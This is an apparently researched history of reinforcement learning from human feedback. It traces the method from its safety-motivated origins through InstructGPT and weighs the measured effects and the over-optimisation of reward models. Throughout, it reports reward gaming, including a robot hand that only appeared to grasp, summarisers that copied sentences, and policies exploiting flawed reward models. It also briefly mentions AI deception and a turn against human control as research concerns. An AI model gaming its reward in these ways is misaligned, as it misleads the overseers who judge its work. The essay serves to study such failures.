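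A year later Christiano and Amodei had results on Atari games and simulated robots. This sequence is the best documentary evidence that the 2017 experiment came from a safety agenda. It also shows that the agenda's idea of a reward predictor trained on human feedback came partly from academic robotics.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is much more guarded than Christiano's blog. It says that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and that invoking them can make the discussion needlessly speculative. It also says that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would probably be useful whatever its relevance to safety. Christiano set a stricter test in *AI alignment topics*, his undated call for research proposals, which asked for work that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general" and named existential risk as a target. The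 paper and the blog probably differ because the paper was for machine-learning researchers, many of whom were sceptical about superintelligence. The blog is the better guide to why Christiano cared, because it was for people who already shared the worry.

### Two announcements in June 2017

DeepMind announced the experiment as safety research on 12 June 2017, and OpenAI did the same the next day. Leike and colleagues wrote that a person's ability to spot and correct undesired behaviour during training was "a crucial part of any safety system", and referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for background.

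Both announcements included a video of the method going wrong. DeepMind showed the endless Pong rallies, and OpenAI showed the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. An interest in how training can fail would explain the choice, although careful researchers in any field report failures. DeepMind, like Knox and Stone before it, also wanted people without technical training to be able to teach machines. It said the method would have to work with less feedback before it could handle real-world problems.

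### The reward-modelling agenda

By November 2018, DeepMind's researchers had a long-term plan for the technique. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They proposed extending the 2017 method to much harder tasks, an approach they called reward modelling. They credited Fürnkranz, Akrour, Wirth and their colleagues with earlier work on learning from preferences.

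The agenda assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption can fail for a yes-or-no question, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell whether a given answer is right. Leike and colleagues thought that asking for an explanation as well would usually solve this problem, since an explanation is easier to check than to devise.

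People cannot evaluate many results without help. Few can evaluate a program in machine code, and nobody can quickly judge the effects of putting a new gene into an ecosystem. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling for such tasks. The user trains a first agent on a task simple enough to judge directly. That agent helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on.

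Suppose the goal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Training it would take many judgements, and each would mean reading a whole book. So the user first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and an educated person can judge how well an assistant does it. The user then judges the novels with the assistants' help, and those judgements train the reward model for the novel-writing agent.

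Leike and colleagues warned that small errors by the assistants might grow at each stage. If the evaluation left out some aspect of the novel, the agent writing it might do anything with that aspect. The agent might also find loopholes in the reward model, and they called the uncertainty over whether people could prevent this in practice "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach. They stressed that they were proposing research to find out whether reward modelling could work, not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

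### Debate and amplification

In 2018, two proposals from OpenAI addressed the same difficulty. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. In their example, the systems are asked where the judge should go on holiday, and one says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". To save human time, a model trained as in the 2017 experiment would predict the judge's verdict in most debates. Debate remains unproven as a safety method. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found a way to reduce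 the enormous amount of computation that the original theory required of an honest debater. But Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, still listed problems that researchers would have to solve, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) objects that cognitive biases undermine the method.

In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A fixed program took the person's place, so the experiments didn't test whether people can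 break up real problems. The model learned only by imitation, but Christiano and his colleagues expected that many important applications would instead need a learned reward function and an agent trained to maximise it.

In the amplification paper of October 2018, Christiano and colleagues referred to "RL from human feedback", three years before the earliest source that Kaufmann and colleagues cite for the modern term. They applied the name to a line of work that began with Knox and Stone and ended with their own 2017 experiment, so at that date, at least, safety researchers were using it for something academics had started.

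### Christiano's account in 2023

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He had long believed that the simplest plausible way to align a model was for people, perhaps with help from AI, to evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it.

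He wanted researchers to study remedies such as amplification. But before 2017, he recalled, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took little interest in the deeper problems. Nobody could build the remedies either, because they also involve learning from expensive feedback. He worked on RLHF to make the remedies possible and to give people a reason to look for them.

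The older texts support most of this. The 2014 post describes the agent that helps its overseer supervise a successor, and the post on reward engineering describes the evaluator who can't detect a copied picture. *Efficient feedback* is about the cost of human judgement. By the end of 2018, the debate paper had proposed using a reward predictor like the one from 2017, and in the amplification paper Christiano and his colleagues expected to need a learned reward. Irving and colleagues also ranked tasks by difficulty, from those people can demonstrate, to those they can only judge, such as the backflip, to those they can't judge without help. The 2017 method was a middle step in that ranking. Christiano and his colleagues published this reasoning years before ChatGPT, so he can't have invented it afterwards to defend himself.

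Christiano's account doesn't fully fit the written record. His claim about what other researchers thought rests on private conversations, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was fairly optimistic about learning a reward from limited feedback. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues said that communicating people's real objectives to agents would itself be a significant step towards solving misalignment. That is a more direct aim than building something to study how it fails. Christiano's emphasis has also shifted. In 2014 he discussed deception mainly as a result of specifying the wrong overseer, and didn't consider it a major concern. By 2023 he was listing a sudden turn against human control as one of two main difficulties, and said he had held this view since 2015.

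The evidence of a safety motive is strongest for Christiano, who wrote a series of posts. It is good for Amodei and Leike, who led or co-wrote other safety papers from the same years. For Tom Brown, who also took part in the 2017 experiment, the only evidence is that he signed a joint paper.

### Whether the motive shaped the method

Safety concerns clearly motivated several of the people who made RLHF work on a large scale. But the basic loop of the 2017 experiment was older, and it came from researchers who wanted better robots. Whether someone with no interest in safety would have designed the experiment differently is a separate question.

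In Christiano's 2014 proposal, Arthur takes each action because Hugh would approve of that action. The agent in the 2017 experiment instead maximised the total reward it expected over time, so it would accept a poor score now for better ones later. In Christiano's terms, it was a goal-directed agent with a learned goal, not an approval-directed one. Hugh was also supposed to consider each action at length, while the contractors spent only seconds on a comparison. Knox and Stone's TAMER is closer to the 2014 proposal because it acts on immediate predicted approval, although its purpose was practical.

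Safety reasoning probably influenced the choice of problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) asked how a modern agent could learn from very little feedback, and proposed training a reward predictor, asking questions selectively, and testing on Atari and robots. The 2017 experiment included all of these. But in the 2016 examples the agent asks for the reward itself, and the comparisons between short clips used in 2017 came from Wilson's group. Christiano and colleagues also described their way of choosing questions as similar to Daniel's.

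Concern about safety may also have affected which failures the researchers looked for. Amodei and colleagues had warned that fixing a reward function before training begins would prevent anyone from improving it later, which might create new vulnerabilities. The 2017 team tested collecting all the comparisons at the start and found that this led to the endless Pong rallies. Akrour's method already used continued feedback, but a researcher who cared only about scores might not have tested training without it.

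Other apparent links are weaker. The 2016 paper suggests that averaging several reward functions might make them harder to exploit. The 2017 program averaged three, but Christiano and colleagues gave a purely practical reason for doing so. In 2018, Leike and colleagues argued that keeping the reward model separate from the policy is good for safety, because people can then check what the agent is trying to achieve. But Akrour's group had already separated them in 2011 without giving any such reason.

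The documented explanation for using real people is a recollection Christiano gave in 2023. He said he had considered using feedback generated by a program, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers, but Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that human feedback would be more compelling. Wanting to persuade an audience fits Christiano's aim of changing researchers' minds about human evaluation, but anyone who wanted the paper to be noticed would have had the same reason.

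Safety researchers also had their own reasons to want the method to be useful. One of Christiano's three main concerns in 2014 was whether an approval-directed agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one. Irving and colleagues wanted safe approaches to be "competitive with unsafe alternatives". Leike and colleagues required that aligned agents cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody would have an incentive to build unaligned agents. By this reasoning, a safety technique fails if companies don't want to use it. RLHF's commercial appeal is therefore not evidence that the safety motive was insincere. Researchers who reasoned this way had good reason to expect that their success would also improve AI products.

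## From game-playing agents to language models, 2017 to 2022

Paul Christiano tried to apply the 2017 method to language models almost as soon as it worked on games. According to his 2023 account, Alec Radford, first author on OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 papers, helped him build a prototype in mid-2017. It used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, and the results weren't promising enough to justify a larger version. Christiano had planned to finish the language-model work in the first half of 2018 and to have a first prototype of iterated amplification around the end of the year. He later judged both timelines about 2.5 times too optimistic.

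Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important area in which to study RLHF. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 he set up a larger team to fine-tune language models, which had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time.

The team published its first results in September 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a book passage cheerfully, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles. The author list fits Christiano's recollection, with Irving last, Christiano as the contact, and Radford, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown also included.

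### One score for a whole answer

Ziegler and colleagues kept the learned reward of the 2017 experiment, but used it to score each answer once, as a whole, instead of at every moment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's later paper on InstructGPT, calls this a "bandit environment", after slot machines, where each pull of the lever is a separate gamble.

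The optimiser still treats each token, a word or part of a word, as a step, but the reward model gives a reward only at the last step. If a summary contains one false sentence, the whole summary gets a lower score, and the score doesn't show which sentence lowered it.

This makes the problem simpler because training doesn't have to account for the distant consequences of an answer. But it is also much harder in another way, because a language model has far more answers to choose from than an Atari player has moves. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, calculated that a sentence of twenty tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, could take about 10⁹⁴ forms. An agent that began by choosing tokens at random would have almost no chance of finding a good one. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start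 from a language model that already writes fluently, and has to avoid making its writing worse.

PPO, the usual optimiser, helps only a little to keep a model close to the original. OpenAI researchers published it in July 2017 as a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. It limits how far the policy moves in a single update, as did the algorithm that trained the simulated robots in 2017. But many small updates can still add up to a large change, so Ziegler and colleagues needed a way to measure the distance from the original model.

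### The divergence penalty

They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Averaging the brake in the standard recipe over the model's answers gives this divergence, so the aim is to

maximise E[r(answer)] − β KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = E[log (π(answer) / π₀(answer))]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, E is an average over the answers π gives, and β again sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens, and developers can apply the penalty one token at a time without changing the total.

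Ziegler and colleagues also give the policy that solves this problem exactly:

π(answer) is proportional to π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

Suppose a model can write only three summaries of a post, and the reward model mistakenly scores gibberish highest. The last three columns show how often the best policy would write each summary.

| Summary | Score | Original model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
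|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0 | 89.99% | 54.7% | 13.5% | Under 0.01% |
| Good | 1 | 10% | 44.9% | 82.0% | 4.3% |
| Gibberish | 2 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 95.7% |

With no penalty, the best policy would be to write gibberish every time. With β at 0.25, the model mostly gives the good summary, because gibberish was so unlikely to begin with that the penalty outweighs its extra point. At 0.1 the penalty is too weak, and the model writes gibberish more often than the good summary. In real training, long gibberish is far less likely than one in ten thousand, because the probabilities of its tokens multiply, so a smaller β can be enough. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

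The penalty keeps the model close to text on which the reward model is reliable, and it also discourages the model from settling on a handful of answers. In the two style tasks, people judged only whether a passage was cheerful or descriptive, so the penalty was also part of the goal and had to keep the passage coherent and on topic. When the researchers removed the penalty in a test that scored cheerfulness automatically, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!"

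A programming error showed that the penalty protects only fluency. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced nonsense, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed natural. The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit passages, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to write only such passages, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

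### From copying to summarising

For the style tasks, the model was tuned on 5,000 human choices, each of the best of four passages. People preferred the tuned model's writing to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

The summaries were less successful, despite high scores. When models were trained with 60,000 human labels, people preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying. The models had become "smart copiers", which skipped the greetings at the start of a post and then copied whole sentences. In the summaries of news articles, 98% of the sentences were copied.

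Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers also suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences because it was quick. Labellers and researchers picked the same best summary out of four less than half the time. The problem came from what people approved of, as it did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

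Ziegler and colleagues blamed how they had collected the data. Like the 2017 team, they had asked for new judgements throughout training. These had to come back quickly, so by the time anyone identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. They decided that in future they would collect judgements in large batches and keep the reward model fixed while the language model trained.

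Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In the follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting comparisons in batches and worked much more closely with the labellers, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. When choosing between two summaries, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another, where chance would give 50%. Summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters were preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. The largest feedback-trained model was still preferred about 65% of the time after an adjustment for its longer summaries. It also summarised news articles well, though its human feedback had covered only Reddit posts.

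Much of the progress between 2019 and 2020 therefore came from managing human labelers better. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and changed parts of the algorithm, but their basic method was the one Ziegler and colleagues had described.

### Into a product

Christiano thought the 2020 result looked ready for production. Some of his team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team. Others, including Christiano, worked on tasks that people could judge only with help from AI. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 experiment at DeepMind, took over his team. The InstructGPT paper of March 2022 names Lowe and Leike as leaders of OpenAI's Alignment team. It also lists Christiano as a main author for work he did before he left.

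The largest change in InstructGPT was the range of tasks. OpenAI wanted one model to write stories, answer questions, brainstorm and rewrite text, so it needed examples of what customers would ask for. Customers seldom gave plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so the researchers hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the first instructions along with good answers. OpenAI trained an early model on these answers and put it online. Most of the prompts for later training came from the requests customers typed into that model.

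The final data consisted of about 13,000 prompts with answers to imitate, 33,000 with human rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons and takes much less work than making 36 separate choices. But when the researchers shuffled these comparisons together as though they were unrelated, the reward model memorised them, so they trained it on all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

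They also added a term to the objective:

maximise E[r(answer)] − β KL(π, π₀) + γ E[log π(ordinary text)]

The last term rewards the model for still predicting text like that in its original training data, and γ sets the term's weight. The researchers added this term because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests. Contractors greatly preferred the finished models to GPT-3.

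### The same people at Anthropic

Amodei and Brown had left OpenAI by then and were at Anthropic, so Anthropic's work on RLHF was not an independent discovery. In a December 2021 paper, Askell and colleagues, including Amodei and Brown, hoped to align general-purpose assistants and warned that more powerful systems "might produce truly devastating results". They did preparatory work for RLHF but did not carry out the reinforcement learning.

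The researchers found that learning from comparisons worked better than imitating good examples when answers varied in quality, as summaries do, and that the advantage tended to grow with model size. It made little difference when answers were simply right or wrong, as when a program either passes its tests or fails. To reduce the need for human labels, the researchers first trained their reward models, which they called preference models, on public evidence of what people like, including votes on Stack Exchange and vandalism that Wikipedia's editors had reversed.

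In April 2022, Bai and colleagues ran the whole RLHF process. They collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, asking workers to try to provoke harmful answers for the harmlessness set. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In *Constitutional AI*, published that December, Anthropic's researchers started by using human feedback to make a model helpful, then looked for another way to make it harmless.

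### Music, molecules and chatbots

Ziegler and colleagues said plainly where their penalty came from: they were "following" two papers by Natasha Jaques and others. In the earlier one, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, began with a network that predicted the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for obeying rules of music theory, while penalising it for moving away from the original network. The objective was

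maximise E[r(melody)] / c − KL(π, π₀)

Multiplying this by c gives the formula that OpenAI used, with c in place of β. Jaques and colleagues, at Google Brain, MIT and other institutions, adapted the idea from control theory and also tried it on text strings that describe drug-like molecules. They wanted the penalty because hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". AI safety researchers had a similar worry about badly specified goals, but this paper's aim was to generate better tunes and molecules.

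The second paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), was about chatbots. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than forty chatbots. They calculated rewards partly from signs that people were enjoying themselves, such as positive sentiment, longer conversations and how often someone typed "ha". A chatbot trained without the penalty learned to ask a question on every turn and ramble to the maximum length, while chatbots trained with it used more natural sentences and became polite and cheerful.

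These rewards were formulas, so the chatbot work lacked a central part of RLHF, a model fitted to people's judgements. Jaques and colleagues cited the 2017 experiment as an example of asking people to press a button, which they argued would not scale. Users of their own chatbots could vote with buttons but seldom did. OpenAI avoided this problem by paying people to give feedback.

The chatbot researchers and OpenAI influenced each other. The chatbot researchers knew about the 2017 experiment, and OpenAI took its penalty from them. Stiennon and colleagues credit the chatbot paper for the penalty and trace their method of fitting a reward model to research on ranking search results.

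### Translators and summarisers

Other language researchers were closer to the full method. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016), from Heidelberg, describes training a translation system that produced one translation at a time and received only a score for it. A user can rate a translation faster than an expert can write a correct one. In April 2017, two months before the Atari experiment appeared, *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) extended the approach to neural networks and to choices between two outputs.

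Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Maryland followed in July. They called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback", using the full modern name fifteen months before Christiano used a version of it in the amplification paper. By November 2020 the phrase had appeared in a paper's title, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. So language researchers were using the name before Anthropic and OpenAI made it famous, although there is no sign that the companies took it from them.

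A program supplied the feedback in all three translation experiments, using BLEU, an automatic score that compares a translation with a reference version. Nguyen and colleagues made the scores more like human ratings by rounding them into a few grades, adding random errors modelled on those of real raters, and simulating raters who were too harsh or too generous. Their training algorithm belonged to the same family as the one Christiano and colleagues used for Atari.

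In May 2018, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler published *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, which used a reward learned from real people's judgements. They asked university students to judge 800 translations, some by giving marks out of five and others by choosing between pairs. They fitted a neural network to the judgements and used its predictions as the reward for training a translation system, which gained more than one BLEU point. This was the complete RLHF loop, applied to language more than a year before Ziegler and colleagues published.

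The marks out of five worked better than the comparisons, once the researchers had adjusted for each rater's habits. OpenAI's team, by contrast, had found that people couldn't give consistent numerical scores. The Heidelberg study had sixteen raters in one group and fourteen in the other, so its result isn't strong evidence against comparisons in general. The two teams did come to agree that reliable raters were important. An earlier attempt to improve translations of product titles using about 148,000 star ratings from users of an e-commerce site had failed, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the ratings were too unreliable.

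At Darmstadt, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) worked on summaries in *APRIL* (also the name of a method that Akrour's group published in 2012). They asked a user to compare summaries, fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the answers, and then ran reinforcement learning against the scores with no person involved. The program built summaries from existing sentences, started afresh for each set of articles, and ran on a desktop computer. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) added neural reinforcement learning in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*.

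The same three researchers and others trained news summarisers on a reward learned from human ratings, and published in September 2019, the same month as Ziegler and colleagues. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reported a small test with 20 articles. Readers rated the summary from the system trained on the learned reward higher for 75% of the articles, and the summary from the system trained on a standard automatic score higher for 15%. Reinforcement learning trained only the part of the system that chose which sentences to use, and a separate network rephrased them, whereas OpenAI's method trained the model that wrote the words.

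Ziegler and colleagues described this as concurrent work. A year later Stiennon and colleagues gave the two papers equal credit, saying that they followed both. The InstructGPT paper also credits work on dialogue, translation and other language tasks as an influence on OpenAI's line of research. For most of these papers, the citations don't show which idea, if any, OpenAI took, though the penalty is a clear exception.

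### How close the others were

In 2018, a university group with no stated fear of advanced AI had the full RLHF process working on language. This is some evidence that RLHF would have been developed without concerns about AI safety, though the dates make that less clear.

| Work | First posted | Source of the reward | Fitted a reward to human judgements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov and colleagues | January 2016 | Automatic score | No |
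| Jaques and colleagues (music) | November 2016 | Hand-written rules | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) | April 2017 | Automatic score | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | July 2017 | Automatic score with simulated errors | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) | May 2018 | Students | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues (2018) | August 2018 | Users, and simulated users | Yes |
| Jaques and colleagues (chatbots) | July 2019 | Mostly users' reactions | No |
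| Böhm and colleagues | September 2019 | Crowdworkers | Yes |

Every system described here that fitted a reward to human judgements came after June 2017, when Christiano and colleagues posted the Atari experiment. The Heidelberg and Darmstadt papers of 2018 both cite it. Böhm and colleagues don't, but three of them had written the Darmstadt paper. These systems therefore can't show what language researchers would have done if safety researchers had not run the 2017 experiment.

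Kreutzer and colleagues, the Heidelberg group, would probably have learned a reward from human feedback without Christiano and colleagues' work, though perhaps a little later. They cite Knox and Stone alongside Christiano and colleagues as having trained a system on a reward learned this way, so they knew of an academic source for the idea. They also had a practical reason to use a learned reward, since they could collect only hundreds of ratings and a translation system trains on millions of sentences.

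The university groups mainly lacked scale. Kreutzer and colleagues had 800 rated translations, while OpenAI bought tens of thousands of comparisons and had a large general-purpose language model to train with them. Neither the Heidelberg group nor the Darmstadt group tried to make an assistant that would follow any instruction. From 2019 on, OpenAI also made its work easier for others to follow by releasing code for a small GPT-2 and some of its human labels, and then the comparisons from its 2020 summarisation work.

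The safety account is strongest on who did the main work. The people who kept applying RLHF to larger language models over five years, despite a failed prototype and a model that only copied, were mostly on safety teams, and they put their reasons in writing. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to use language because amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all require people and AI systems to communicate. In the same passage, they also gave reasons that sound commercial, chiefly that imitation can't correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes by itself.

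Companies with no interest in safety had that second reason too. By 2018 one of them had tried to train its translation system on customers' ratings, and Facebook was asking its users to rate translations out of five stars. Without the safety teams, it seems quite plausible that someone would have applied RLHF to a large language model a year or two later than they did, but a ten-year delay seems very unlikely.

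## Measured effects on usefulness and on alignment

The importance of a one- or two-year delay in RLHF depends on how much RLHF itself matters. The clearest public measurements of its effects come from OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, published in March 2022. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 in several ways and paid contractors to compare the models' answers.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the ordinary GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But GPT-3 was a weak baseline because nobody had trained it to answer requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also compares the largest InstructGPT model with models of the same size that were better prepared to answer requests. The margins of error are between two and four percentage points.

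| Rival with 175 billion parameters | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

The third row comes closest to testing RLHF itself, since both models had the same supervised fine-tuning and only InstructGPT then went through reinforcement learning. RLHF made a clear difference, though people still preferred the answer from the model trained only by imitation about a quarter of the time. But InstructGPT also benefited from the contractors' rankings, so the result doesn't show how well imitation would have done if OpenAI had spent the money for those rankings on more written answers.

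The choice of examples mattered too. OpenAI trained one model on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both academic collections. These models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons against a model trained to imitate contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Academic collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, while about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

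RLHF also needed little computing compared with the original training. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) Supervised fine-tuning alone took 4.9. These figures leave out the contractors' time. OpenAI concluded that, for its customers' tasks, aligning existing models would be more cost-effective than training larger ones.

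### Truthfulness, toxicity and obedience

The gains in alignment were more mixed. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, according to the paper's introduction. The results section calls the improvements "small but significant", and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

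When prompted to use respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when prompted explicitly for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model trained only to imitate human-written answers was the least toxic, but people liked its answers least in this test, perhaps because they were very short. RLHF did not significantly improve results on two tests of social bias.

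InstructGPT had become better at following instructions. OpenAI had asked contractors to put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training, and described the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. The model also answered nonsensical questions as if they made sense. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its meditative state.

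Some faults probably came directly from the feedback. When the model was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. OpenAI suspected that this was partly because it had told labellers to reward modesty about the model's knowledge, and the reward model had learned to give hedged answers higher scores.

### Why ChatGPT is not a clean test

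Many people first noticed RLHF through ChatGPT, but RLHF was only one of the differences between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Two models that OpenAI sold to developers offer a better comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had written and model answers that people had rated 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and PPO.

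Scale, a company that supplied OpenAI with human feedback for text-davinci-003, compared that model with the older text-davinci-002 in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* With four worked examples in the prompt, the newer model classified 87.2% of 250 Yelp reviews correctly and the older one 91.6%, a difference of 11 reviews. With no examples, the newer model was more than 30% more accurate than the older one, and about as accurate as the older one had been with examples. The newer model was also much better at writing poems that rhymed. Its summaries were about 65% longer, and when Scale asked for a single sentence, it wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model.

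*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the models on 21 academic datasets. The newer text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two, classifying sentiment and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers concluded that RLHF made the newer model's answers more human-like without directly improving its performance. They tested text-davinci-002 on at most 1,000 examples per dataset and text-davinci-003 on all of them, so small differences between the two are unreliable.

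Together the two studies suggest that RLHF made a model easier to use without adding much to its knowledge. But even this comparison is confounded, because the newer model may have had better data. OpenAI said that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model. The older model had also learned from human ratings, because people had chosen which of the model's answers it should imitate, so both models had received RLHF in the broad sense. The comparison therefore tests the reward model and reinforcement learning, and provides little evidence about the value of human feedback in general.

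OpenAI also trained ChatGPT for conversation and gave the public a simple way to use it, and the underlying models had improved a good deal since GPT-3 came out in 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano called the difference between the two davinci models "modest" and gave more weight to these other changes. A clean test would have compared two chat assistants that differed only in the reinforcement learning and were offered to the public in the same way, but OpenAI released only one.

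### What happens when training goes too far

OpenAI had seen summarising models exploit a reward model's mistakes in 2020, but measuring this over-optimisation carefully would have required more human judgements than researchers were willing to pay for.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a model to label answers instead. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, optimised a language model against each one, and measured how the gold score changed.

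The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on improving. The researchers tried two kinds of optimisation, reinforcement learning and "best-of-n", in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They found that these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

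Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constants α and β depend on the method, the reward model and its data. This β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty in the RLHF recipe.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks when d is 2, which corresponds to the reward model picking the best of about 148 answers. When d is 4, which corresponds to about 24 million answers, the gold score is back where it started. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

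Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The usual KL penalty slowed the language model's drift from the original model, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without a penalty. Stopping the training early would have had much the same effect. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

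The other remedy, which the 2017 experiment relied on, is to ask for fresh judgements. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested it on a small language model over four rounds. In each round, a gold model judged the latest answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model. Over-optimisation became less severe, especially when they kept the comparisons from every earlier round. For most versions of the method, though, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

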